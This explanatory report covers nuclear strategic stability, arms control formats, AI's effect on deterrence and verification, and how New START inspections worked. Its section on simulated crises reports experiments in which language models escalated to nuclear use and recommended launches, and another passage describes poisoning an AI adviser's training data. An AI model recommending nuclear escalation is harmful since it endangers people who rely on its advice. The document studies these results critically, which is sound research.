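# Strategic Stability Talks and Arms Control in the Age of AI: Formats and Transparency

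## What strategic stability, arms control and transparency mean

As of December 2026, no treaty limits the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, the world's two largest. The last one, New START, expired in February. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Two months earlier, China and the United States had agreed to hold a dialogue on artificial intelligence and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. What these talks could achieve depends on a few terms that officials and journalists often use loosely.

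Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first or to race to build more weapons. Kroenig (2024), in *Strategic stability in the third nuclear age*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, defines it only as the lack of an incentive to strike first. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, follows the nuclear policy scholar James Acton and adds the lack of an incentive to race. The wider definition is more useful for judging arms control, since two countries can both feel safe from surprise attack and still spend decades competing to build more weapons.

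Governments use the phrase even more broadly. Xi Jinping has promoted "constructive strategic stability" as a framework for relations with Washington. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, interprets this as an attempt to prolong a trade truce and give China more time. Russian doctrine has a related concept, "strategic deterrence", which Zatsepina explains includes both military and non-military measures, in peacetime and in war. A meeting on "strategic stability" may therefore be as much about tariffs or Taiwan as about missiles.

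### Why a vulnerable force invites attack

Suppose two countries, A and B, each have ten missiles at a single base whose location the other knows. Each missile carries several warheads, so five missiles are enough to destroy the other side's ten. Neither country wants a war, but the side that fires first would suffer far less than the side that fires second. As an invented example, say A loses nothing in peace, 20 in a war it starts, and 100 in a war B starts. If A thinks B will attack with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, while its loss from striking first is a certain 20. When *p* is above one in five, A expects to lose less by striking first.

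B can make the same calculation. B knows that A will fire if A becomes suspicious enough, so any sign that A is nervous makes B think an attack is more likely, and B's precautions then alarm A. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) described this compounding of fears as a "multiplier" effect and asked whether two perfectly rational players could fall victim to it.

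Now suppose that each side moves its missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find. Each country then has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. Starting a war no longer prevents retaliation, so A would lose perhaps 95 by shooting first instead of 20, and it would have to be 95 percent sure of an attack before shooting first made sense. The submarines reduce the payoff for acting on fear without changing either country's intentions.

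This way of thinking complicates disarmament. Schelling pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* that concern about surprise attack can favour allowing more missiles rather than fewer, because deterrence depends on how many survive the enemy's strike. Suppose ten survivors are enough to deter, and each attacking missile carries one warhead with an even chance of destroying its target. Under a cap of 20 missiles a side, an attacker that fires all 20 leaves an average of ten, and a single hidden extra missile pushes the expected number below ten. Under a cap of 200, the attacker needs about 880 missiles to get the survivors down to ten. A cheat would have to hide nearly 700 missiles instead of one, so on these assumptions the higher cap is both more stable and easier to police.

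But this depends on how many warheads each missile carries. If each carries five, 200 missiles are enough to deliver 1,000 warheads, and the attacker has the advantage again. Kroenig therefore lists limits on particularly destabilising types of weapon as well as limits on totals.

Deciding which real weapons count as second-strike forces is harder. China has built large fields of missile silos, and Kroenig finds it implausible that Beijing merely wants a survivable force, because silos are easy targets. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China may now keep up to 34 warheads with its operational forces. They think this is meant to strengthen China's ability to retaliate once it has the early-warning system it is developing. The two views are closer than they seem, because a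 missile in a known silo can reliably retaliate only if it is launched before the incoming warhead lands. Its value therefore depends on the quality of the warning.

Warning is one part of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state learns of an attack and orders and uses its own weapons. Satellites and radars must detect a launch, officers must judge whether it is real, a leader must decide, and the order must reach the crews, perhaps within minutes. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" whenever the warning lights flashed. A force that can survive an attack gives a state time to check whether the alarm is false.

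Kristensen and Korda say that AI already contributes to many of these systems, and that analysts assume it is mostly used for support work such as predictive maintenance and training simulation. Human control is the principle that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Governments have not agreed on exactly what this requires.

### Talks, confidence-building and arms control

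Rivals can have good reasons to help keep each other's missiles safe. Country A is better off if country B is sure it can retaliate, because B then has no need to shoot early. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in *Dædalus* in 2005, Schelling argues that schemes against surprise attack are part of a serious military policy rather than a renunciation of it.

Talks are the loosest kind of cooperation, and they produce understanding. The P5 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which other members forgo nuclear weapons. They negotiated a shared dictionary, to which the P5's *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) added 60 terms and a chapter on verification. According to its preface, the glossary has no legal status and changes no existing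 commitment. This result is modest but useful, because officials cannot negotiate a limit on deployed weapons if they mean different things by "deployed".

A confidence-building measure is a practical step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. For example, a hotline lets a leader ask the other side about something radar has just detected. Advance notice of a missile test makes the other side less likely to mistake it for an attack.

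Arms control is agreed restraint on the numbers, types, deployment or use of weapons. Sources differ on what else the term covers. Kroenig counts inspections and launch notifications as part of arms control, while *Coming to terms with security*, a United Nations lexicon, treats confidence-building separately from arms limitation.

The distinction is useful because the tools work on different parts of the problem. In the example of A and B, talks and hotlines lower *p*, each side's estimate that the other is about to attack, but they leave ten missiles on one base. An agreement to ban multi-warhead missiles or disperse the force changes how much each side stands to lose, so it still helps when trust has collapsed and hotline calls go unanswered.

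### Transparency and verification

Transparency means deliberately showing others what one has or does, whether or not they can check it. In 2024 the US government disclosed that its military stockpile had held 3,748 warheads in September 2023, though no Russian or Chinese inspector had counted them. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) records this figure in an estimate that the Federation of American Scientists has since updated with 2026 figures. Verification means checking that a party does what it agreed to do, so it requires an agreed obligation. It can happen largely out of public view, when governments exchange data that they do not publish.

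Negotiators have four main tools, which work best in combination:

- National technical means are a state's own satellites and sensors, which it uses to check others without their help. They can count silos and submarines in port but usually cannot see how many warheads sit inside a closed missile.
- In a data exchange, each party hands over a list of what it has and where. The list gives the other side a specific claim to test.
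- Notifications keep the list current, by reporting for instance that a missile has moved to a repair plant or that a bomber has left service.
- In an on-site inspection, one party's officials visit the other's bases and compare what they find with the declared figures. If the inspectors choose the site at short notice, a few visits can put a whole list at risk of exposure.

Each of these also carries a danger for the state that discloses information, because information that proves compliance can also help a rival plan an attack or catch up. This is called the transparency–security trade-off. For example, a list of missile locations that proves compliance with a cap also gives a rival a list of targets. Submarines deter because nobody knows where they are, so a treaty can reasonably require states to disclose how many they have but not where they are patrolling.

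### Legal and political promises

A treaty binds its parties under international law. It usually needs domestic approval, which in the United States requires two thirds of the Senate, and it normally sets out how a party may leave. A politically binding agreement is a promise between governments that has no legal force, often made in a joint statement. Leaders can conclude one quickly, and their successors can drop it just as quickly. After the Shenzhen summit, Vladimir Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

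A legally binding treaty offers less protection than it seems to. No court can compel a nuclear power to comply, and Kristensen and colleagues note that in 2023, with New START still in force, the United States and Russia both stopped exchanging the public data on deployed warheads and launchers that the treaty required. Whether an agreement is legally binding also does not determine whether it provides for inspections. The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the two countries was legally binding but had no inspections of its own, while the Vienna Document on conventional forces in Europe is only politically binding but provides for them.

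### The size of the arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The table gives estimates by Kristensen and colleagues for the beginning of 2026. The military stockpile consists of warheads available for use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Military stockpile | Total warheads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
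| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 9,745 | 12,187 |

These figures are less certain than they look. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia's stockpile held about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 more likely. That difference of 200 warheads is nearly the size of Britain's entire arsenal. Estimating is also getting harder. The end of New START removed the treaty declarations that outside analysts had relied on, Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would do the same.

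Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, China's stockpile is about a sixth the size of the American one and a seventh the size of the Russian one. Beijing cites this gap as its reason for refusing three-way reduction talks. American analysts tend to focus on the growth of China's stockpile. A paper from Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes three nuclear "peers" and expresses doubt that the Cold War model of arms control can be adapted to them. In warhead numbers, "peer" is at best a forecast. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), China will have only about a quarter as many warheads as either Russia or the United States has now, even if it passes 1,000 by 2030.

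China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 it already had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either. The choice of what to count is therefore a major part of any negotiation. A freeze on warheads would lock in China's numerical disadvantage, an equal ceiling at the American level would allow China to have six times as many warheads as it has now, and a limit on land-based launchers would restrict China the most.

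### Four questions for each case

Any format for talks or agreements has to specify who takes part, what is covered, what the parties disclose, and who can verify those disclosures. Membership determines whose forces count toward any limits, and the United States will judge a two-party cap differently when a third country outside it is expanding its arsenal.

An arms control agreement has to cover something that the parties can define and preferably count. For nuclear weapons, they can count warheads, launchers or missile types. For AI, the choice is less obvious. An agreement might cover one use, such as launch decisions, or the development of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. For frontier AI, one possible unit is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Even the name of the subject is unsettled. The White House calls its new talks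 with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and US government documents since September 2026 use "super intelligence" for AI in general.

The parties may disclose anything from a statement of intent to a list of serial numbers, and their disclosures may be checked by a rival's inspectors, an international body, each side's own satellites or nobody at all. According to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, the US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties generally had a narrow scope, often only one type of weapon or delivery system, and robust verification, which allowed two hostile governments to rely on them.

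## How AI affects nuclear deterrence and the checking of agreements

Past treaties limited things that satellites and inspectors could find and count, such as silos and launchers. AI is making some of these easier to find, which helps inspectors count them but also helps any military that wants to destroy them. Militaries are also adding AI to the warning systems and staff work that leaders would rely on in a crisis, and this software is very hard to count.

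### Finding missiles and submarines

Mobile missile launchers survive by avoiding detection. During the Cold War, analysts had few photographs of the roads and forests where launchers might hide. Satellites now produce more images and radar data than people can examine, but software can sort through them and combine them with intercepted signals. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that new technologies could together let a state track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers continuously, which would weaken deterrence and could set off an arms race.

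Outside researchers have already studied North Korean missile bases using little more than commercial satellite photographs, according to *AI and ISR*, an online essay on military surveillance. The essay adds that a moderately large group of radar satellites, which can see through cloud and at night, could plausibly keep an almost constant watch on most areas where mobile missiles might deploy. Governments have wanted this kind of surveillance for years. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by the American foreign policy think tank FPRI, reports that the United States, China and Russia were using the search for these missiles as a test case for bringing AI into their militaries, partly because each feared falling behind.

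China has particular reason to worry because its ability to retaliate depends heavily on mobile missiles. It always has one of its six Type 094 missile submarines on patrol, but CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes them as far noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters, from which their missiles cannot reach most of the US mainland. China also has few bombers that could carry out a retaliatory strike.

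But finding some launchers is not enough to disarm a country. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that an attacker would have to find the mobile launchers, track every submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes, while also stopping the victim from launching on warning. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, independently of the others, five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one.

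If the outcomes are not independent, and the attacker's software tends to work everywhere or fail everywhere, the chance of complete success could be much higher, perhaps close to 95 percent. But if the software failed, nearly all 100 launchers would survive and could fire back. The attacker could not know beforehand which would happen, because only a war would fully test the software.

Physical limits also help protect mobile missiles and submarines. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres, so the attacker must track it throughout the flight and be able to redirect the weapon, or else fire from much closer. Submarines are even harder to find because radar and light do not travel far through seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound. AI can pick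 a faint sound out of the noise, but only if the sound reaches a sensor. Fetter and Sankaran expect new technology to help the hider too, with better ways of deceiving an enemy and more robust communications and warning.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. This seems right for a strike that relies only on finding weapons, but an attacker could combine methods. A podcast episode by Luisa Rodriguez lists disabling the command network and improving missile defences as two other ways to undermine retaliation. If defences could reliably stop five missiles, destroying 95 of 100 launchers might be enough.

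Fear of such a strike can also do damage long before anyone is able to carry it out. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn that a state worried about its second-strike force may build more kinds of weapons or adopt a policy of launching on warning. China's new silos and early-warning system fit this pattern, although other motives could also explain them.

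### Warning, advice and time pressure

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening or miss a real one. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was a false alarm.

How much an alarm should worry a leader depends on how likely an attack already was. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 1,000. The warning system never misses an attack, but it raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is only about 50%. In the earlier example of countries A and B, that chance would lead a country with exposed missiles to fire first, but not a country with its missiles on hidden submarines. AI that makes forces easier to find therefore makes every error in a warning system more dangerous.

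Better software could reduce false alarms. If it cut them to one day in 10,000, an alarm in this example would be right about 91 percent of the time. But nobody could be confident of the real figure, because nuclear crises are rare and, as Zatsepina notes, governments may still be keeping many close calls secret. An AI system would therefore learn from a record with large gaps, and its output would not show them. Zatsepina is most concerned about systems that work as designed and still misread the other side. Russian and Western officials think about deterrence differently, and software built on one side's assumptions could mistake the other's signalling for preparation to attack.

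Some analysts hope that AI will give leaders more time to decide. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, lists this among AI's possible benefits, since faster analysis of sensor data leaves people more time to think. The experience of conventional war is less encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces identify targets, let twenty people in one army corps match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and used the time saved to attack thousands of targets quickly. If two militaries both speed up in this way in a nuclear crisis, their leaders may have less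 time than before.

People in a hurry may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, sometimes even against contrary evidence. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that commanders will choose from a list of responses generated by an algorithm. This would matter even if no machine had the authority to launch weapons, because commanders would not be choosing among the options the algorithm had left out.

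Greater accuracy can make this bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officers would be especially likely to believe a mistaken early-warning system if it had been right every day for the previous ten years. Distrusting a system that is correct can also kill people. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

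Training may reduce automation bias. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to this bias than 702 members of the public in nine countries. This is a little reassuring, but the cadets were volunteers answering a survey that typically took 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the training made the difference.

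### Attacks on nuclear command systems

Missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. Su and colleagues warn that AI could make non-nuclear weapons a greater threat to nuclear command systems, and that such weapons could let even countries without nuclear arms disrupt a nuclear power's forces. Nuclear-armed states have started to account for advanced conventional weapons in their doctrines. Kimball says that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons in its 2025 war with Pakistan. That war stayed conventional, but a government whose command posts or missile bases are under attack cannot know where the attacks will stop.

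Cyber operations add another uncertainty. AI can speed up the search for weaknesses in the software that command systems run on. An attacker might also tamper with the data used to train an AI adviser so that it gives bad advice in a crisis. Su and colleagues point out that such systems are opaque, which would make the tampering hard to notice. A defender who discovers an intrusion may struggle to tell whether the hackers are only spying or preparing to shut the system down.

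The risk grows when nuclear and conventional forces share a network. The US military is building Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a system that uses AI to gather information from all the armed services and speed up commanders' decisions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the plans for the system include integrating nuclear command and control. Suppose that in a conventional war China disables part of such a network to slow down American ships and aircraft. If the same links carry nuclear warnings or orders, Washington may think China is preparing a nuclear strike, though China might have had no such intention and might not have known what else the network carried.

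### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the recent alarm about AI and nuclear war comes from a single experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then privately chose its actual move from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

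In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, and in 76 percent at least one side threatened a strategic strike. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

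The game's rules explain some of this. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's move with one to three steps more aggressive. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents of this kind. A critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 forced escalations across the 21 games and objects that Payne's totals combine them with the models' own choices, although Payne does state that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war.

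The scoring matters more. On every turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. Escalation was therefore often a good strategy, so a high rate of it is weak evidence that the models are inclined towards nuclear war.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) reached a similar suspicion by running their own games. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using these weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few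 times, and their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they cannot tell which difference mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Language models learn from published writing, and the literature on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing it. Both explanations could be true, since a model may have learned a great deal about escalation and still escalate only when a game rewards it.

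Later experiments have used more models and many more runs. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on a single move against an opponent that could not retaliate, and told them that the country's leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch at least 93 percent of the time in every version. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test with the question always in English, Claude recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese.

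Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers. GPT-5.2, one of the eight, almost never recommended a nuclear launch in this test but almost always did in Touchent's game, so a figure from any one of these experiments reflects the set-up as much as the model.

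The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the questions, and for 24 percent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The answers varied by country as well, with the models choosing nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real doctrine.

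On the benchmark's arms control questions, two of the models, GLM and Gemini, declined to cooperate about 70 percent of the time. This is less alarming than it sounds because the only choices were to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as real negotiators probably would.

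None of these experiments shows how human leaders would behave. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they warn that a working system with its own instructions and documents could behave differently from the models they tested. Developers have since released newer models. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already help to shape what human strategists discuss. For that use, inconsistency may be a more serious problem than aggression, because a staff officer who asks a question once sees one confident answer and no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

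### Why AI is hard to put in a treaty

Governments worried about these dangers might try to ban, for example, AI that recommends nuclear options or tracks missile submarines. They would then have to check that the other side was complying. Nuclear inspectors have solved similar difficult problems before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz recall that the two looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

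Inspectors have no equivalent way to measure AI. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher but not the software its crew is using. Even with full access to a model, inspectors would struggle to establish how it will behave, because researchers cannot yet prove from its inner workings what it will do in untested situations. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions are also hard to verify, since a command post with a person in charge looks much like one where the person approves whatever the computer suggests.

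Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile that a treaty requires a country to destroy, but watching someone delete a program proves very little if another copy could be stored elsewhere. Many military uses of AI also have civilian versions that no government would give up. Software that recognises lorries in satellite images can estimate traffic at a port or search for missile launchers, and switching between these uses may require only new training data.

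Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, add that private companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. These companies have commercial interests, and a government may need new laws before it can promise restraint on their behalf. AI also changes quickly while treaties take years to negotiate, so a definition that works when talks begin may no longer work by the time countries sign.

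Perry World House accepts that these obstacles are real but thinks people often overstate them. It argues that the pace of AI research matters less than the pace at which militaries can adopt the results, which is much slower because they have to change their training, doctrine and routines. An agreement reached now could therefore stay relevant for years. It also sees an advantage in the role of companies, because some of their standards and testing practices are already public and negotiators can refer to those more easily than to a secret weapons programme.

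The first argument has some support. The Pentagon started Project Maven, after which the Maven Smart System is named, in 2017, and large-scale use in war came nine years later. But once a military has built such a system and trained people to use it, it can replace the model with a better one fairly quickly. That change might make a rule about the model's capabilities obsolete, but not a rule about who must approve a decision. The second argument is weaker for nuclear systems. Public tests cover a company's commercial model, but a military would probably add its own instructions and secret data, and the published results might then no longer apply.

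This favours agreements about how organisations use AI over agreements about the software itself. Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. Limits on training frontier AI are a partial exception, because they could rely on monitoring chips and data centres, which are physical.

### Using AI to check agreements

The software that helps a military search for launchers can also help a treaty inspector. It can compare today's satellite image of a missile base with last month's and point out a new building or an unusual number of vehicles. It can do this for thousands of sites, leaving human analysts to study the few that have changed. Zatsepina considers this possible in theory but thinks it would need transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. That seems too strict for satellite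 monitoring, because each country can run its own software on its own images without the others' agreement. Trust becomes a problem later, when a country accuses another of cheating and has to justify the accusation.

Errors are a serious obstacle even without deception. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings large enough to hide a banned missile, and ten of them do. If detection software spots nine of the ten and wrongly flags just 1 percent of the other buildings, it produces about 109 alerts, of which 100 are false. An alert is therefore a good reason to look more closely, with another sensor or a short-notice inspection. But a government that treated every alert as a violation would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve, and could destroy a treaty that the other side was largely obeying.

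A country that wants to cheat will also try to fool the software. It can use decoys and camouflage, or move missiles when no satellite is overhead. If the parties share their monitoring tools, a cheat can test its camouflage against the software until something works. But if they keep the tools to themselves, the accused can dismiss any finding as the output of secret software, or claim that the accuser faked the images. In a dispute, the parties will probably need evidence that people can check for themselves, for example by examining the original photographs or sending an inspector.

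How much error an agreement can tolerate depends on what it limits. Software that missed one hidden missile in ten would be a poor safeguard for the earlier cap of 20 missiles a side, where a single hidden missile mattered. Under the cap of 200, the same software would find more than 600 of the nearly 700 missiles that a cheating side would have to hide.

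## New START: how the last inspection system worked and ended

New START let the United States and Russia count the warheads on each other's missiles despite their mutual distrust, which makes it a good benchmark for any later agreement. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010, and it came into force on 5 February 2011. Each side had seven years to get down to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the last limit was meant to stop either side from keeping spare launchers that it could quickly fill.

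The warhead limit was partly an accounting convention. Each missile counted as the number of warheads it actually carried, but each heavy bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry many. The Federation estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers, so the number of usable weapons was always higher than the official count. For missiles, New START was stricter than the 1991 START treaty, which assigned a set number of warheads to each launcher. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out that the old method gave only an upper limit. Counting the warheads actually on a missile required physical inspection.

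### The instruments

Twice a year, each side sent the other its figures, including its total of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, so an inspector who found a missile at a base other than the one listed would have evidence that the entry was false or outdated.

Each side updated these figures by notifying the other whenever a missile entered or left service. Each also had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other could point a satellite at the site. This partly made up for the lack of permanent monitors at the factory gates, an omission listed in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. By the official US count, the two sides had exchanged 25,449 notifications by 1 February 2023, or about six a day.

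Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites (U.S. State Department, 2010). The two sides could exchange flight data from up to five missile tests a year. Officials were supposed to meet at least twice a year in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where they could discuss questions such as whether a new kind of weapon fell under the treaty.

Each side could also carry out 18 on-site inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides these into ten "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" visits to sites with only non-deployed ones. The 1991 treaty had allowed 28 inspections, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that inspectors could collect in one Type One visit what had previously taken two.

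The official tally also records 328 inspections, all before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. The full quota for both sides over nine years is 324, so the two sides must have used nearly every visit available to them.

### One inspection, step by step

Suppose a team of up to ten American inspectors wants to check a Russian base that has 30 missiles and, according to Russia's figures, 90 warheads. The team gives at least 32 hours' notice before landing at one of two agreed airports, but it doesn't have to name the base until four hours after it arrives. Each airport serves a fixed list of bases, so the choice of airport narrows the possibilities. Russia would still have to fix or hide any discrepancies at every base on that list to be sure of passing the inspection.

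Within an hour of the deadline for naming the base, the Russians must restrict activity there. They may not take away missiles or any container large enough to hold one, or add or remove warheads. The Russians have 24 hours to bring the team to the base, where they hand over a written list of how many warheads are on each missile. The team leader chooses one missile for a warhead count only after receiving the list.

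Suppose the inspectors choose missile 17, which is listed with three warheads. They compare the silo's coordinates with the declared ones to make sure their hosts have taken them to the right silo. They watch the silo open and look inside the vehicles that come and go, in case one is carrying off extra warheads.

The Russians may prepare the front of the missile out of the inspectors' sight and put a separate cover over each warhead. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to look at the front of the missile from within five metres. If there are three covered warheads, the declaration for missile 17 is correct. The inspectors learn the number of warheads, which the treaty limits, and very little about their design.

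There may also be a fourth object that the Russians describe as non-nuclear. They have to demonstrate this, and can do so with a neutron detector. They first measure the background radiation at least 50 metres away. The object passes if its reading is no higher than the background plus four times the square root of the background. With an average background of 400 counts, the threshold is 480. A harmless object would exceed that by chance only about once in 30,000 tests.

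### How one missile can test a whole list

Checking one missile out of 30 is a stronger test than it seems, because the Russians must commit to a number for every missile before they know which one the Americans will choose. Suppose the base really has 120 warheads instead of the declared 90. If Russia has put one extra warhead on every missile, the inspectors will find an extra one whichever missile they choose. If it has put three extra on each of ten missiles, the inspectors have a one in three chance of picking one of those. Russia could avoid being caught at the base by listing the true numbers, but they would then contradict the total it had already declared.

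The same reasoning applies to the whole force. If a fraction *f* of the missiles carry more warheads than declared, the chance of finding at least one of them in *n* random checks is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for a hypothetical force of 400 missiles, with two extra warheads on each overloaded missile and ten checks a year.

| Overloaded missiles | Extra warheads | Chance of detection in one year | Chance of detection in three years |
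|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 8 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 40 | 40% | 79% |
| 40 | 80 | 65% | 96% |
| 200 | 400 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

Inspectors would probably miss a tiny violation, but a militarily significant one would be very hard to hide for long. The risk of detection can therefore deter cheating even if inspectors never find any, as the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) also says.

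The table is somewhat optimistic. Some Type One visits went to bomber bases, which left fewer than ten for missiles. The calculation also covers only missiles on the list. A missile hidden in an undeclared building could not be selected for inspection, so finding it would depend on satellites, factory notifications or spies.

### How the system stopped

The inspections ended first. In March 2020 the two governments agreed to halt them because of COVID-19, and inspections never resumed. The two sides kept exchanging data and notifications, and in early 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty by five years, the most it allowed. In 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return. The following January, the United States for the first time accused Russia of breaching the treaty, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

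Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and arms control talks involved Britain and France. A week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but responded by withholding its own data, and from June its notifications too. The U.S. State Department (2023) described these countermeasures as reversible steps to bring Russia back into compliance, but Russia did not return to compliance.

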